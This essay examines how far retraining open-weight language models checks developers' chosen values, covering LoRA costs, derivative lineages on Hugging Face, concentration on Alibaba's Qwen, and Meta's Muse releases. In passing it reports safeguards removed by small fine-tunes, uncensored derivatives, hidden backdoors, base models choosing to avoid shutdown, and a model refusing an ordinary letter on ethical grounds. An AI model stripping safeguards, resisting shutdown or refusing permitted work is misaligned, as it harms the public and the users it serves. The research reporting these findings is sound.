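# How far the retraining of open-weight AI models depends on a few developers releasing them

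## What retraining an open model can change, and what it needs from others

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model can continue a text plausibly. Most companies with the strongest models keep the file on their own servers and sell access, but others publish it. As Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, anyone with sufficient hardware can then run the model privately or customise it.

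Customising a model can include changing its values. Values here are the positions its answers take on questions of judgement, such as whether a country should restrict immigration, and the requests it refuses. Somebody who dislikes the values a developer chose can train the model towards others. But almost nobody who does this could have built the model from scratch, so the freedom to retrain depends on the organisations that build models and publish the weights (releasers, for short).

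### How training gives a model its values

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each next one. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Its saved weights are the pretrained checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The larger model has 32 billion parameters (individual weights). It was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, and then on much smaller sets of selected material and long documents.

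Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies instructions paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

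Anyone who has the weights can use the same techniques. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. The term is also used in "supervised fine-tuning", a step in the developer's own post-training. The model that a fine-tuner starts from is the parent model, and the result is a derivative.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The common cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it:

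W′ = W + γBA

B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 16 needs about 131,000, less than 1% of that. The 2026 survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* cites a fine-tune of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that trained only 37.7 million parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, an American AI start-up that sells fine-tuning, found in experiments that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on datasets of the size usual in post-training. LoRA falls behind once the data exceed what the small matrices can store, so it can't be used to pretrain a model cheaply.

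In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much each stage of training shapes a model's values. They trained base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on public datasets and put 550 value-laden questions to them at intervals. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, and it came early. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, its neutrality hardly changed and its support for immigration rose by 0.15. Neither dataset is about immigration. Preference optimisation on standard data then changed little, because the better and worse answers in each pair mostly expressed the same values.

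This helps outsiders, because supervised fine-tuning is also the simplest technique to run. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can undo an existing political leaning. They made eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama whose answers to survey questions ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, then trained each one again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of opinions brought all eleven back to balance. Direct preference optimisation on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture. The questions were multiple-choice and the training data covered their substance, so the result shows that outsiders can change the answers they think to train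 on, but it is weaker evidence about everything else.

Models also acquire values during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, in 45% of test scenarios. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, around 1% of the tokens, cut this to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were still 34% and 9%. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an earlier finding that additional fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust.

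A fine-tuner can replace the developer's post-training fairly easily but inherits much of what the model learned in pretraining, though some of that could be changed too. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, which somebody else could attempt on an existing base model. They would need the pretrained checkpoint, and some developers publish only the finished assistant, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Project Greenhouse* that good results on the behaviours a retrainer tests don't prove that every unwanted behaviour or hidden backdoor is gone.

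### The fine-tuning check and its four conditions

Suppose a developer decides that its model will take a particular position on abortion. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, a user who objects can either accept that position or stop using the model. The developer can also change the position or withdraw the model at any time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers a developer has over a model it hosts, including monitoring use, revoking access and updating safeguards, and notes that the developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy. Whoever downloads a copy can retrain it without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, and can offer the result to other people who objected to the original.

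The argument for fine-tuning as a check on developers is that a developer's choice of values is less binding if others can replace it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a version of this argument, saying that open-weight models distribute power and help resist control by a single developer.

The same document treats that resistance as a hazard, because anyone who can replace a model's politics can also remove its refusal to help with a crime. Technical fixes have not blocked the harmful use while allowing the other. Researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful retraining, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), others reversed those protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough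 data can undo any model's safeguards. Research that treats retraining as a danger therefore provides some of the best evidence that it works as a check.

On closed models the check acts only indirectly. Outsiders cannot take a closed model's weights and retrain them as they please. What they can do is retrain an open one and hope that users of the closed one find it good enough to switch. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

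1. A strong enough model exists.
2. Outsiders can download its weights.
3. The licence allows them to change the model and serve the result.
4. Retraining works, at a cost outsiders can bear.

Whether an open model is strong enough depends on the use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Somebody who wants a chatbot with a different view of immigration would hardly notice that gap, but a company choosing a model for difficult professional work might well notice it.

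Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that over 60% of the reported licences were permissive, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT. They also found derivatives with freer licences than the parent model's terms seem to permit, so hobbyists do not always let a licence stop them. A business with paying customers has more to lose by breaching a licence, and serving a retrained model to large numbers of people would require such a business.

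Outsiders control only the retraining itself. Someone must first have paid for a strong model, and its developer decides whether outsiders get the weights and on what terms.

### Why retraining costs so much less than pretraining

A standard approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic, as Thinking Machines do for a single weight matrix. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and addition on the way forward through the network. On the way back it takes part in two more, one to pass the error signal to earlier layers and one to work out how the weight itself should change. That makes three multiply-adds, or six operations.

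The illustrative figures below apply the formula to a model with 32 billion parameters, about the size of the larger Olmo 3. The figure of 45 billion tokens for a developer's full post-training is the total that *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives for the Olmo 3 family.

| Training run | Tokens | Operations | Pretraining costs |
|---|---|---|---|
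| Pretraining | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Full post-training | 45 billion | 8.6 × 10²¹ | about 130 times more |
| Full fine-tuning by an outsider | 100 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 60,000 times more |
| The same with LoRA | 100 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 90,000 times more |

The 60,000 figure is six trillion tokens divided by 100 million, because the number of parameters cancels out. LoRA cuts compute by a further third, from roughly six operations per weight to four, because frozen weights don't need updates. It may save less in practice. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports a small test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with LoRA runs that needed more steps and used 85% to 95% as much compute as full fine-tuning. The memory saving is probably larger. Thinking Machines says full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips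 as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it.

The cheapest retraining costs very little. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, lists the prices that Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, Tinker, charged from July 2026. At those rates, 100 million tokens cost about $410 on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and $118 on a 35-billion-parameter one that uses only 3 billion parameters for each token. Data, testing and failed runs cost extra. Model size is less of a barrier than it was. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement says any customer can fine-tune the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, although *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still regards fine-tuning and serving the largest open models as a matter for well-resourced actors. Serving a model of that size to the public remains expensive.

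The 60,000 figure makes retraining look cheaper for an outsider than it can be, because it describes a single small run. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pretraining and 9 on post-training. They had to repeat the post-training stages with different settings, and testing the results took up much of the machines' time. They put the cost of the whole 56 days at $2.75 million, using 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour each. Nine days at that rate costs about $440,000. Adjusting an existing assistant's values costs hundreds of dollars, while redoing all of post-training from a base model may cost hundreds of thousands. Most fine-tuners choose the cheaper option. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* advises using a base model only for research or for running the full post-training pipeline, and otherwise starting from a model its developer has already post-trained.

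At the other extreme, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A fine-tuner who spends a few hundred dollars is building on that kind of spending by someone else, and could not get a comparable model for that money without it.

### Copies already made and models still to come

A developer that changes its mind about releasing a model can take down the download page, but anyone who saved the files still has them. Relying on a hosted service is riskier. Huynh notes that in June 2026 Tinker retired all the models it had launched with, including its Llama 3 models. The weights still existed, but customers had to take their fine-tuning elsewhere.

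Lin and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees a developer will release further models under the same licence. The next model might be proprietary, have tighter terms, or suit different needs. An organisation can keep using and training the checkpoint it has, but if its whole strategy is to fine-tune each new release, it may reach what they call a "dead end".

If every open release stopped today and closed models kept improving at their present pace, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months after a year. Fine-tuners could narrow this gap somewhat. They could still give their models values of their own choosing, but fewer and fewer users would have a reason to accept those models in place of closed ones. The open models already released are enough to keep retraining possible, but retrained models need new open releases to remain a check on closed developers.

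### Open weights and fully open models

A model has open weights if anyone can download them, whatever the licence says and whether or not the developer discloses the data and code. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Lin and colleagues propose a strict test of openness. They represent training as a network of artefacts, such as datasets and weights, linked by the computations that turn some artefacts into others. A model passes if everything upstream of it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. A fine-tune of an ordinary open-weight model fails, however thoroughly its maker documents the fine-tuning, because the original model's pretraining data are not public.

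Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Unlike most open releases, Olmo 3 has public data and code for every stage of training.

Full openness lets outsiders influence the values that enter in pretraining, because they can remove texts from the data, or add some as Tice and colleagues did, and train again from the start. It also lets others keep developing the recipe after the original developer stops. But they have to pay for the computing. Lin and colleagues did their pretraining mostly on a handful of chips, but they were building a tool for ranking search results, and they call it unrealistic to compete with the large laboratories across the board. Repeating the pretraining alone for a general model of Olmo 3's size would cost about $2.3 million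 at the computing price Ettinger and colleagues use.

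## How few developers the fine-tuned models descend from

People who upload a derivative model to Hugging Face can name the model it was made from. Researchers can trace these declarations back to find which models the rest descend from and who released them. Most derivatives come from a small number of parent models, and in early 2026 a majority of new ones were based on models from one company, Alibaba. These shares alone don't show how much fine-tuners depend on Alibaba, because those who chose its models might have done nearly as well with others.

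### Tracing derivatives to their parents

In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced 98,436 of 109,211 models (90.1%) back to 161 root models. Each root model had more than 100 descendants, and 26 had more than 1,000. To build the sample, they started from 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, about half of which listed the models they used. These lists gave 2,975 models, and a program then followed the fine-tuning links from each one up to its ancestors and down to all its descendants.

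The sampling method raises the 90.1% figure, so it is not the share for the whole site. A large family enters the sample if an application uses any of its members, while a model that nobody has fine-tuned enters only if an application uses that model itself. The figure is even less reliable as a share for chatbots, because the sample also includes image generators and models that only classify or index text.

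Laufer and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by taking all 1.86 million models then on the site. They counted 191,072 links from a parent model to a fine-tune and 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. The average fine-tune therefore shares its parent with about 1,250 others, though a few parents with very many fine-tunes raise that average.

A later snapshot is similarly lopsided. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 685,139 related models from records of February 2026. It contained 61,386 models with no parent, but most models had few derivatives or none, and a small minority had a great many. The largest connected group held 43.7% of the network and included models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. This group contains more than one family because people also merge models by combining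 their weights, and a merge of two unrelated models connects their families.

Wei and colleagues also asked whether derivatives become starting points in their turn. They took 29,286 models that had both a parent and descendants, and scored each one by what other people made in the 90 days after it appeared:

MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

X is the number of later models that build on the derivative alone, Z the number that build on its parent alone, and Y the number that build on both. The score (the Model Disruption Index) runs from −1, when all later models build on the parent alone, to 1, when all build on the derivative alone. The average was −0.53, and the most common scores were close to −1. These scores are low partly because even a successful fine-tune scores low if its parent is much more popular. For example, a fine-tune that attracts 10 descendants, which is a good result, scores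 −0.90 if its parent attracts 200 others. Even so, retrainers seem to start mostly from the original release and seldom from one another's work.

Far more organisations make models than have produced one with a large family of descendants. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) examined a Stanford catalogue of 418 models and found that more than 150 organisations had released at least one by early 2025. Ninety-five of them first appeared in 2023. But roughly half of new models were closed or had unclear terms, so fewer organisations had released models that others could retrain.

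### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) focused on the roughly 1,500 language models that matter most for current development. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and left out copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. The table gives shares of the derivatives that appeared in a given month.

| Parent's developer | Between November 2023 and January 2024 | February 2026 |
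|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | 57% | at most 4% |
| Meta (Llama) | 25% | 11% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1% | 69% |
| All European developers | 58% | 4% |
| All Chinese developers | 10% | 70% |

Meta's share first rose, to 44% in August 2024, soon after it released Llama 3.1. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 that September and began to take share from both Meta and Mistral. The 69% may overstate Alibaba's usual share a little, because it released Qwen3.5 in the same month, but Lambert and Brand put its share at 40% or more from May 2025 onward. Nearly all of the Chinese share was Alibaba's, although several other Chinese companies were releasing very capable models by then.

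Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It is close to 0 when many small firms share a market and 1 when a single firm has all of it. For February 2026, Alibaba's and Meta's shares alone give 0.69² + 0.11² ≈ 0.49, close to the 0.5 for a market split evenly between two firms.

Hugging Face's own figures from August 2026 also put Qwen first. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count as 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. The Qwen count was 4.7 times Llama's, and people were adding between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the same figures, attributes Qwen's lead to Alibaba's steady releases, wide range of model sizes and use of the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion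 body, gives both numbers and presents the smaller one as the count for Hugging Face alone.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which tracked downloads over the longest period, found a rather different pattern. It used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of every kind. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, and the share of companies as a group fell from about 70% to 37%, with individual users and online communities gaining most of the difference. Concentration did not begin to rise again until 2025. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models less than a year old and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen together had about 14%.

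These results are compatible with heavy dependence on a few parents. Much of the spread came from image generation, where thousands of people published small adapters for one model, Stable Diffusion. As Longpre and colleagues discuss, a download of a derivative can be credited either to its uploader or to the developer of its parent. Their ranking of developers credits the uploader, and its top entry, with 16.4%, is a community account that repackages other organisations' models. But they also plotted developers' shares with the parent's developer credited instead, and the largest developers' shares fell on that measure too.

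Lambert and Brand found that models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads, and Alibaba leads in that range. But a retrainer who wants to compete with closed models needs a large parent, and other developers lead among large models. Lambert and Brand's May 2026 list of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters has five from DeepSeek, two from Meta, and one each from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Four of those five developers are Chinese, and Meta's two entries are versions of one model from July 2024. American developers do better between 100 and 250 billion parameters, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about six times as many downloads as any other model.

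According to The AI Wire, most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were further developments of Chinese models. If the Chinese releases stopped, these American ones would presumably stop too, or at least no longer improve in the same way.

### What the counts leave out

One developer can account for several root models. When a developer uploads several sizes of the same model separately, Laufer and colleagues treat each size as the root of its own family, so Qwen1.5 alone accounts for several. Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The 161 roots that Ma and colleagues found could therefore belong to a much smaller number of organisations, which they did not count. Some of the models with the most descendants, such as Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, are also irrelevant to the fine-tuning check because they are old and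 weak, and nobody would leave a current assistant for a retrained GPT-2.

All the family trees rely on what uploaders declare about their models' parents. Wei and colleagues found usable declarations for 29% of the 2.56 million models they examined. The other 71% must include both original models and derivatives whose makers never named a parent, in unknown proportions.

Many derivatives are copies compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This lowers quality somewhat but isn't meant to change the model's values. Quantised copies made up 18% of Wei and colleagues' network. Of Hugging Face's 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 28,531 (19%) were conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Lambert and Brand's shares are the better guide here because they exclude such copies.

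Fine-tunes and adapters change a model's behaviour, and Wei and colleagues counted about 514,000 of them. Most of their makers probably wanted better performance on a task such as translation or coding. Such training can shift a model's values by accident, as Bhatia and colleagues found with their general-purpose datasets, but it isn't meant to replace the developer's choices. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) comes closest to counting deliberate changes. It found 12,360 repositories of models altered to refuse fewer requests, about one for every forty fine-tunes and adapters in Wei and colleagues' network. Of these, 57% derived from Western models, chiefly Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, so Alibaba is less dominant among them. The count doesn't cover models retrained to hold different political views.

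Downloads are an even looser guide to use. They overstate the use of some small models because automatic software tests download the same ones over and over. Longpre and colleagues cite a popular program for serving models whose tests download an old Meta model that hardly anybody uses. Downloads can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Longpre and colleagues reduced the overstatement by counting one download per user per day and, for most purposes, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. They can't correct the understatement from the logs.

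It is hard to tell from these numbers how much retrainers need a particular parent, because Alibaba's 69% records what people chose while several other releases were available. Between the end of 2023 and the start of 2026, retrainers moved from Mistral to Meta and then to Alibaba, and each time the new parent was at least as good as the old one. That history suggests they could leave Alibaba too, if another organisation is releasing comparable models at the time. The leading parent's share therefore probably exaggerates how much retrainers depend on one company, and it is a poor guide to how much they depend on the whole group of releasers.

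### Whether a check that few people use is a check

Hardly anyone uses a model with altered values. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Use in applications is similarly concentrated. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports that, among models used in public applications on the site, the most-used tenth account for 79.8% of the links between models and applications. A sceptic could conclude that retraining is a hobby with no effect on the companies whose models most people use.

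The reply is that retrained open models can act as a check simply by being available. Suppose a developer is considering whether its assistant should promote one side of a political dispute. If dissatisfied users could easily switch to a retrained open model, the developer has a reason to hold back, and if it does, those users never switch. Low use of retrained models is therefore what we would expect if the check worked. Similarly, a shop with no nearby competitor may keep its prices down because it knows that one could open. The check also doesn't require many retrained models, since one good one could serve everybody who objected.

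The argument depends on a credible threat that people would switch models, and fairly quickly. Some customers do. Lambert and Brand have figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models. Llama's share of the open-model traffic there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% the following month. But these customers are mostly programmers who can change models with little effort, and Longpre and colleagues regard OpenRouter's users as too narrow a group to represent the rest. Somebody with years of conversations in one company's app is likely to be much slower to leave. The switches were also between models from different developers, presumably because of quality and price, so they aren't direct evidence of whether people would switch over values.

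On balance, the reply is good enough that we can't conclude from the low use of retrained models that they have no effect. Showing an effect would require evidence that a developer moderated its model's values because it feared losing users to a retrained one, and counts of derivatives and downloads aren't evidence of that. The threat from retrained models also fades once new open releases stop, so a patient developer could wait it out.

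### Releasers that would stop for the same reason

If the check needs at least one organisation to keep releasing strong models, how much it helps to have many releasers depends on why they would stop.

In an example with invented numbers, eight developers release open-weight models, and each has a 30% chance of stopping within some period. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight stop is 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%.

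Now suppose that there is a 10% chance of a shock that affects everybody, and that under the shock each releaser stops with probability 90%. To keep each one's overall chance at 30%, the chance of stopping without the shock, q, has to satisfy

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × q = 0.3

which gives q ≈ 23.3%. The chance that all eight stop is then

0.1 × 0.9⁸ + 0.9 × 0.233⁸ ≈ 4.3%

That is about 650 times the figure for independent releasers, although each releaser has the same 30% risk in both cases. Nearly all of the 4.3% comes from the shock. This happens even though the correlation between any two releasers in the example is only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always do the same thing.

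| | Independent causes | With the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| All of 8 releasers stop | 0.007% | 4.3% |
| At most 1 of the 8 continues | 0.13% | 8.2% |
| All of 16 releasers stop | 0.0000004% | 1.9% |

The last row shows why adding releasers helps less than one would expect. Going from eight releasers to sixteen divides the risk of a complete stop by about 15,000 if the causes are independent, but by less than four with the shared shock. If the shock were certain to stop every releaser, the risk could never fall below 10%, however many releasers there were.

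Several developers could stop releasing weights for the same reason. Four of the five developers behind the most downloaded very large models are in one country, so a single government could restrict all four. Companies that release weights to win customers for other products may all stop if doing so is no longer profitable. However, a company might keep releasing because its rivals have stopped, leaving it as the only supplier of new models to retrain. Nobody can estimate these correlations from the derivative counts, but they do mean that a ninth Chinese company with the same business model would add less protection than a university or foundation with a different source of money and under a different government.

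Distribution also depends heavily on one company, Hugging Face, which runs the main site for downloading models. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), Lee, Li and Widder studied llama.cpp, a free program that many people use, directly or inside other tools, to run open models on their own machines. The program's founding team, including core maintainers, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. If the company changed its rules or failed, retrainers would be affected at once, whichever parent model they used. They could recover from that more easily than from an end to pretraining, because copies of the files already exist in many places and other sites, such as the Chinese ModelScope, also distribute them.

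## Meta: from Llama to a closed Muse Spark and back to open weights

Of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted for August 2024, 44% were based on Meta's Llama models. In April 2026 Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private. It released the weights of a small model four months later and those of a version of Muse Spark in October. This episode gives some evidence of how much retrainers lose when a large developer stops releasing weights and what might lead it to resume, neither of which derivative counts can show.

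### Llama and the first signs of a change

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his best-known case for open weights in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way it depended on Apple's phones. He also argued that releasing Llama did Meta little harm. Meta did not sell access to its models, so free copies took no revenue from it, and competition was so intense that releasing any one model gave up little advantage. These arguments rested on Meta's circumstances at the time, and by 2026 Meta was selling access to its models.

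Llama 4 followed in April 2025. VentureBeat describes mixed reviews and, eventually, admissions of gaming benchmarks. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained the model on test questions, but a Meta executive denied this at the time in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Someone at Meta told Big Technology that the company had fallen behind on reasoning and other critical techniques. Zuckerberg has since said that Meta was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*.

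Meta then rebuilt its AI operation. In June 2025, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Life After Llama*, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.

Meta first publicly signalled a change in release policy on 30 July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter, that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to choose carefully what it opened. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a hint that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. The stated reason was safety, but Meta's latest model was then Llama 4, so the concern must have been about future models. Because Zuckerberg named no model and gave no date, a company that had built its products on Llama could have taken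 the letter as a warning but could not have planned around it.

### Meta's reasons for closing Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It offered the model through its app and website, and gave selected software developers a private preview (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

Meta did not present the closure as permanent. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised on the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Shortly before the launch, the news site Axios had reported that Meta planned to release open versions eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and check that open versions added no new level of risk. Siegler, in *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, was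 unimpressed by the word "eventually" and expected Meta to copy Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed and release smaller, less capable ones later.

The launch announcement gives no reason for withholding the weights. Wang gave one within three months in a Bloomberg interview, summarised in Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy didn't work*. He said the model had triggered high-risk areas early in training, "particularly around bio risk", and that other risks were elevated too. By this account, Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary because it could not contain those risks in an open release.

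This seems to conflict with the launch announcement, in which Meta placed Muse Spark "within safe margins" on every severe risk it had measured. But Meta added that the finding held for the model's deployment context, which was a service on Meta's own servers. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which set Meta's release rules at the launch, lists open and closed release as separate kinds of deployment. Meta first rates a model's risk before adding safeguards. If the rating is high, it may deploy the model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

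As safeguards for Muse Spark, Meta filtered the pretraining data, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and put guardrails around the running system. Someone with the weights could run the model without those guardrails and fine-tune away the refusals, which would leave mainly the data filtering. The model could therefore be safe enough to offer as a hosted service but not to release for download.

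So Wang's explanation is coherent, but it is harder to tell whether safety was the deciding reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Under the framework, the chief AI officer approves each deployment, and the final decision may take into account factors outside the framework. Wang could have kept the model closed for commercial reasons without breaking any of Meta's rules.

Meta had stronger commercial reasons to keep its weights closed than in 2024. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Meta was considering paid subscriptions for its chatbot and had committed between $115 billion and $135 billion to capital spending for 2026. If a company publishes the weights of a model it sells access to, other hosts can sell the same model, perhaps for less. Muse Spark was also worth more to rivals than Llama 4 had been. According to *Life After Llama*, it came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence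 Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, with 52 points against 57 for the two leaders.

Siegler notes that some competing Chinese developers seem to have used Llama as a base for their own models. Meta has also used other companies' open models. Quartz reports that Meta trained Muse Spark partly with openly available models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, using a technique that a Meta spokesperson described as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A closed model can thus owe some of its quality to other companies' open releases, so its developer has a reason to want those releases to continue even while it makes none.

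I can't separate the safety motive from the commercial one on this evidence, because either would have led Meta to the same decision in April.

### What Llama's users kept and lost

Llama's users kept the models they had downloaded, under the original licence terms. But after waiting a year for a successor, they could no longer expect one.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's letter, 30 July 2025 | Closed Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | just over 8 months |
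| Closed Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer, 10 August 2026 | 4 months |
| Closed Muse Spark | Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | just over 6 months |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Glimmer | 16 months |
| Llama 4 | Muse Spark Open | 18 months |

The last two rows matter most to retrainers. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka welcomed Glimmer's release as something that had not happened "since the good old Llama days". For a year and a half, anyone set on retraining a large Meta model had to use Llama 4 or an older one. Progress was fast in that time, and Meta says its new methods reached the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute.

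Retrainers could instead switch to another company's model. They would have to repeat the fine-tuning, because a LoRA correction fits only the weight matrices it was trained on, but they could reuse their training data and tests. A small run costs a few hundred dollars, and they would also have to check the result and adapt any software built around the old model.

Most retrainers seem to have switched away from Llama before Meta moved to a closed model, judging by Llama's falling shares of new derivatives and of OpenRouter traffic. The closure therefore did less damage than it would have in 2024, when Llama was the most common base for retraining, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if the leading releaser of open weights stopped.

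Some developers still felt Meta's move to a closed model as a loss. Osmani describes that reaction and partly shares it, though he thinks competition, safety and regulation gave Meta reasons for caution. *Life After Llama* stresses that Meta had been the leading American champion of open weights. Losing that champion would matter most to organisations that can't use a Chinese parent model because their customers or governments object. They still had American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, but fewer developers to choose from.

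### The return to open weights

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, distilled from Muse and meant to run on people's own machines, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Retrainers could adapt it cheaply and sell the result. Because Glimmer was trained on Muse's outputs, it presumably took on some of the values that Meta had given the larger model.

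Zuckerberg explained the return to open weights in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published the same day. His main argument is about the balance of power. Because people disagree about values, he writes, no single superintelligent system could be benevolent to everyone, so safety has to come from many people having capable AI that serves their own goals. He criticises other laboratories for using alignment to enforce a central set of values, citing a model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents because it considered standardised testing unethical.

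This is close to the argument for the fine-tuning check, but Zuckerberg's main remedy is for everyone to have a personal agent, supplied by Meta, that follows its user's goals. Users would still rely on Meta to decide how far the agent follows those goals. On weights, he promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new AI division was running. That makes the pause sound organisational, whereas Wang had attributed it to biological risk, though both may have played a part.

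Critics disputed the argument about power itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked why Meta thought anyone could control a system much smarter than people. Fortune (2026) reports that he pointed to incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. If nobody can control systems that smart, giving everyone a copy would not produce the balance Zuckerberg describes. The objection is weaker against releasing today's models, which people can mostly control, but their misuse remains a problem.

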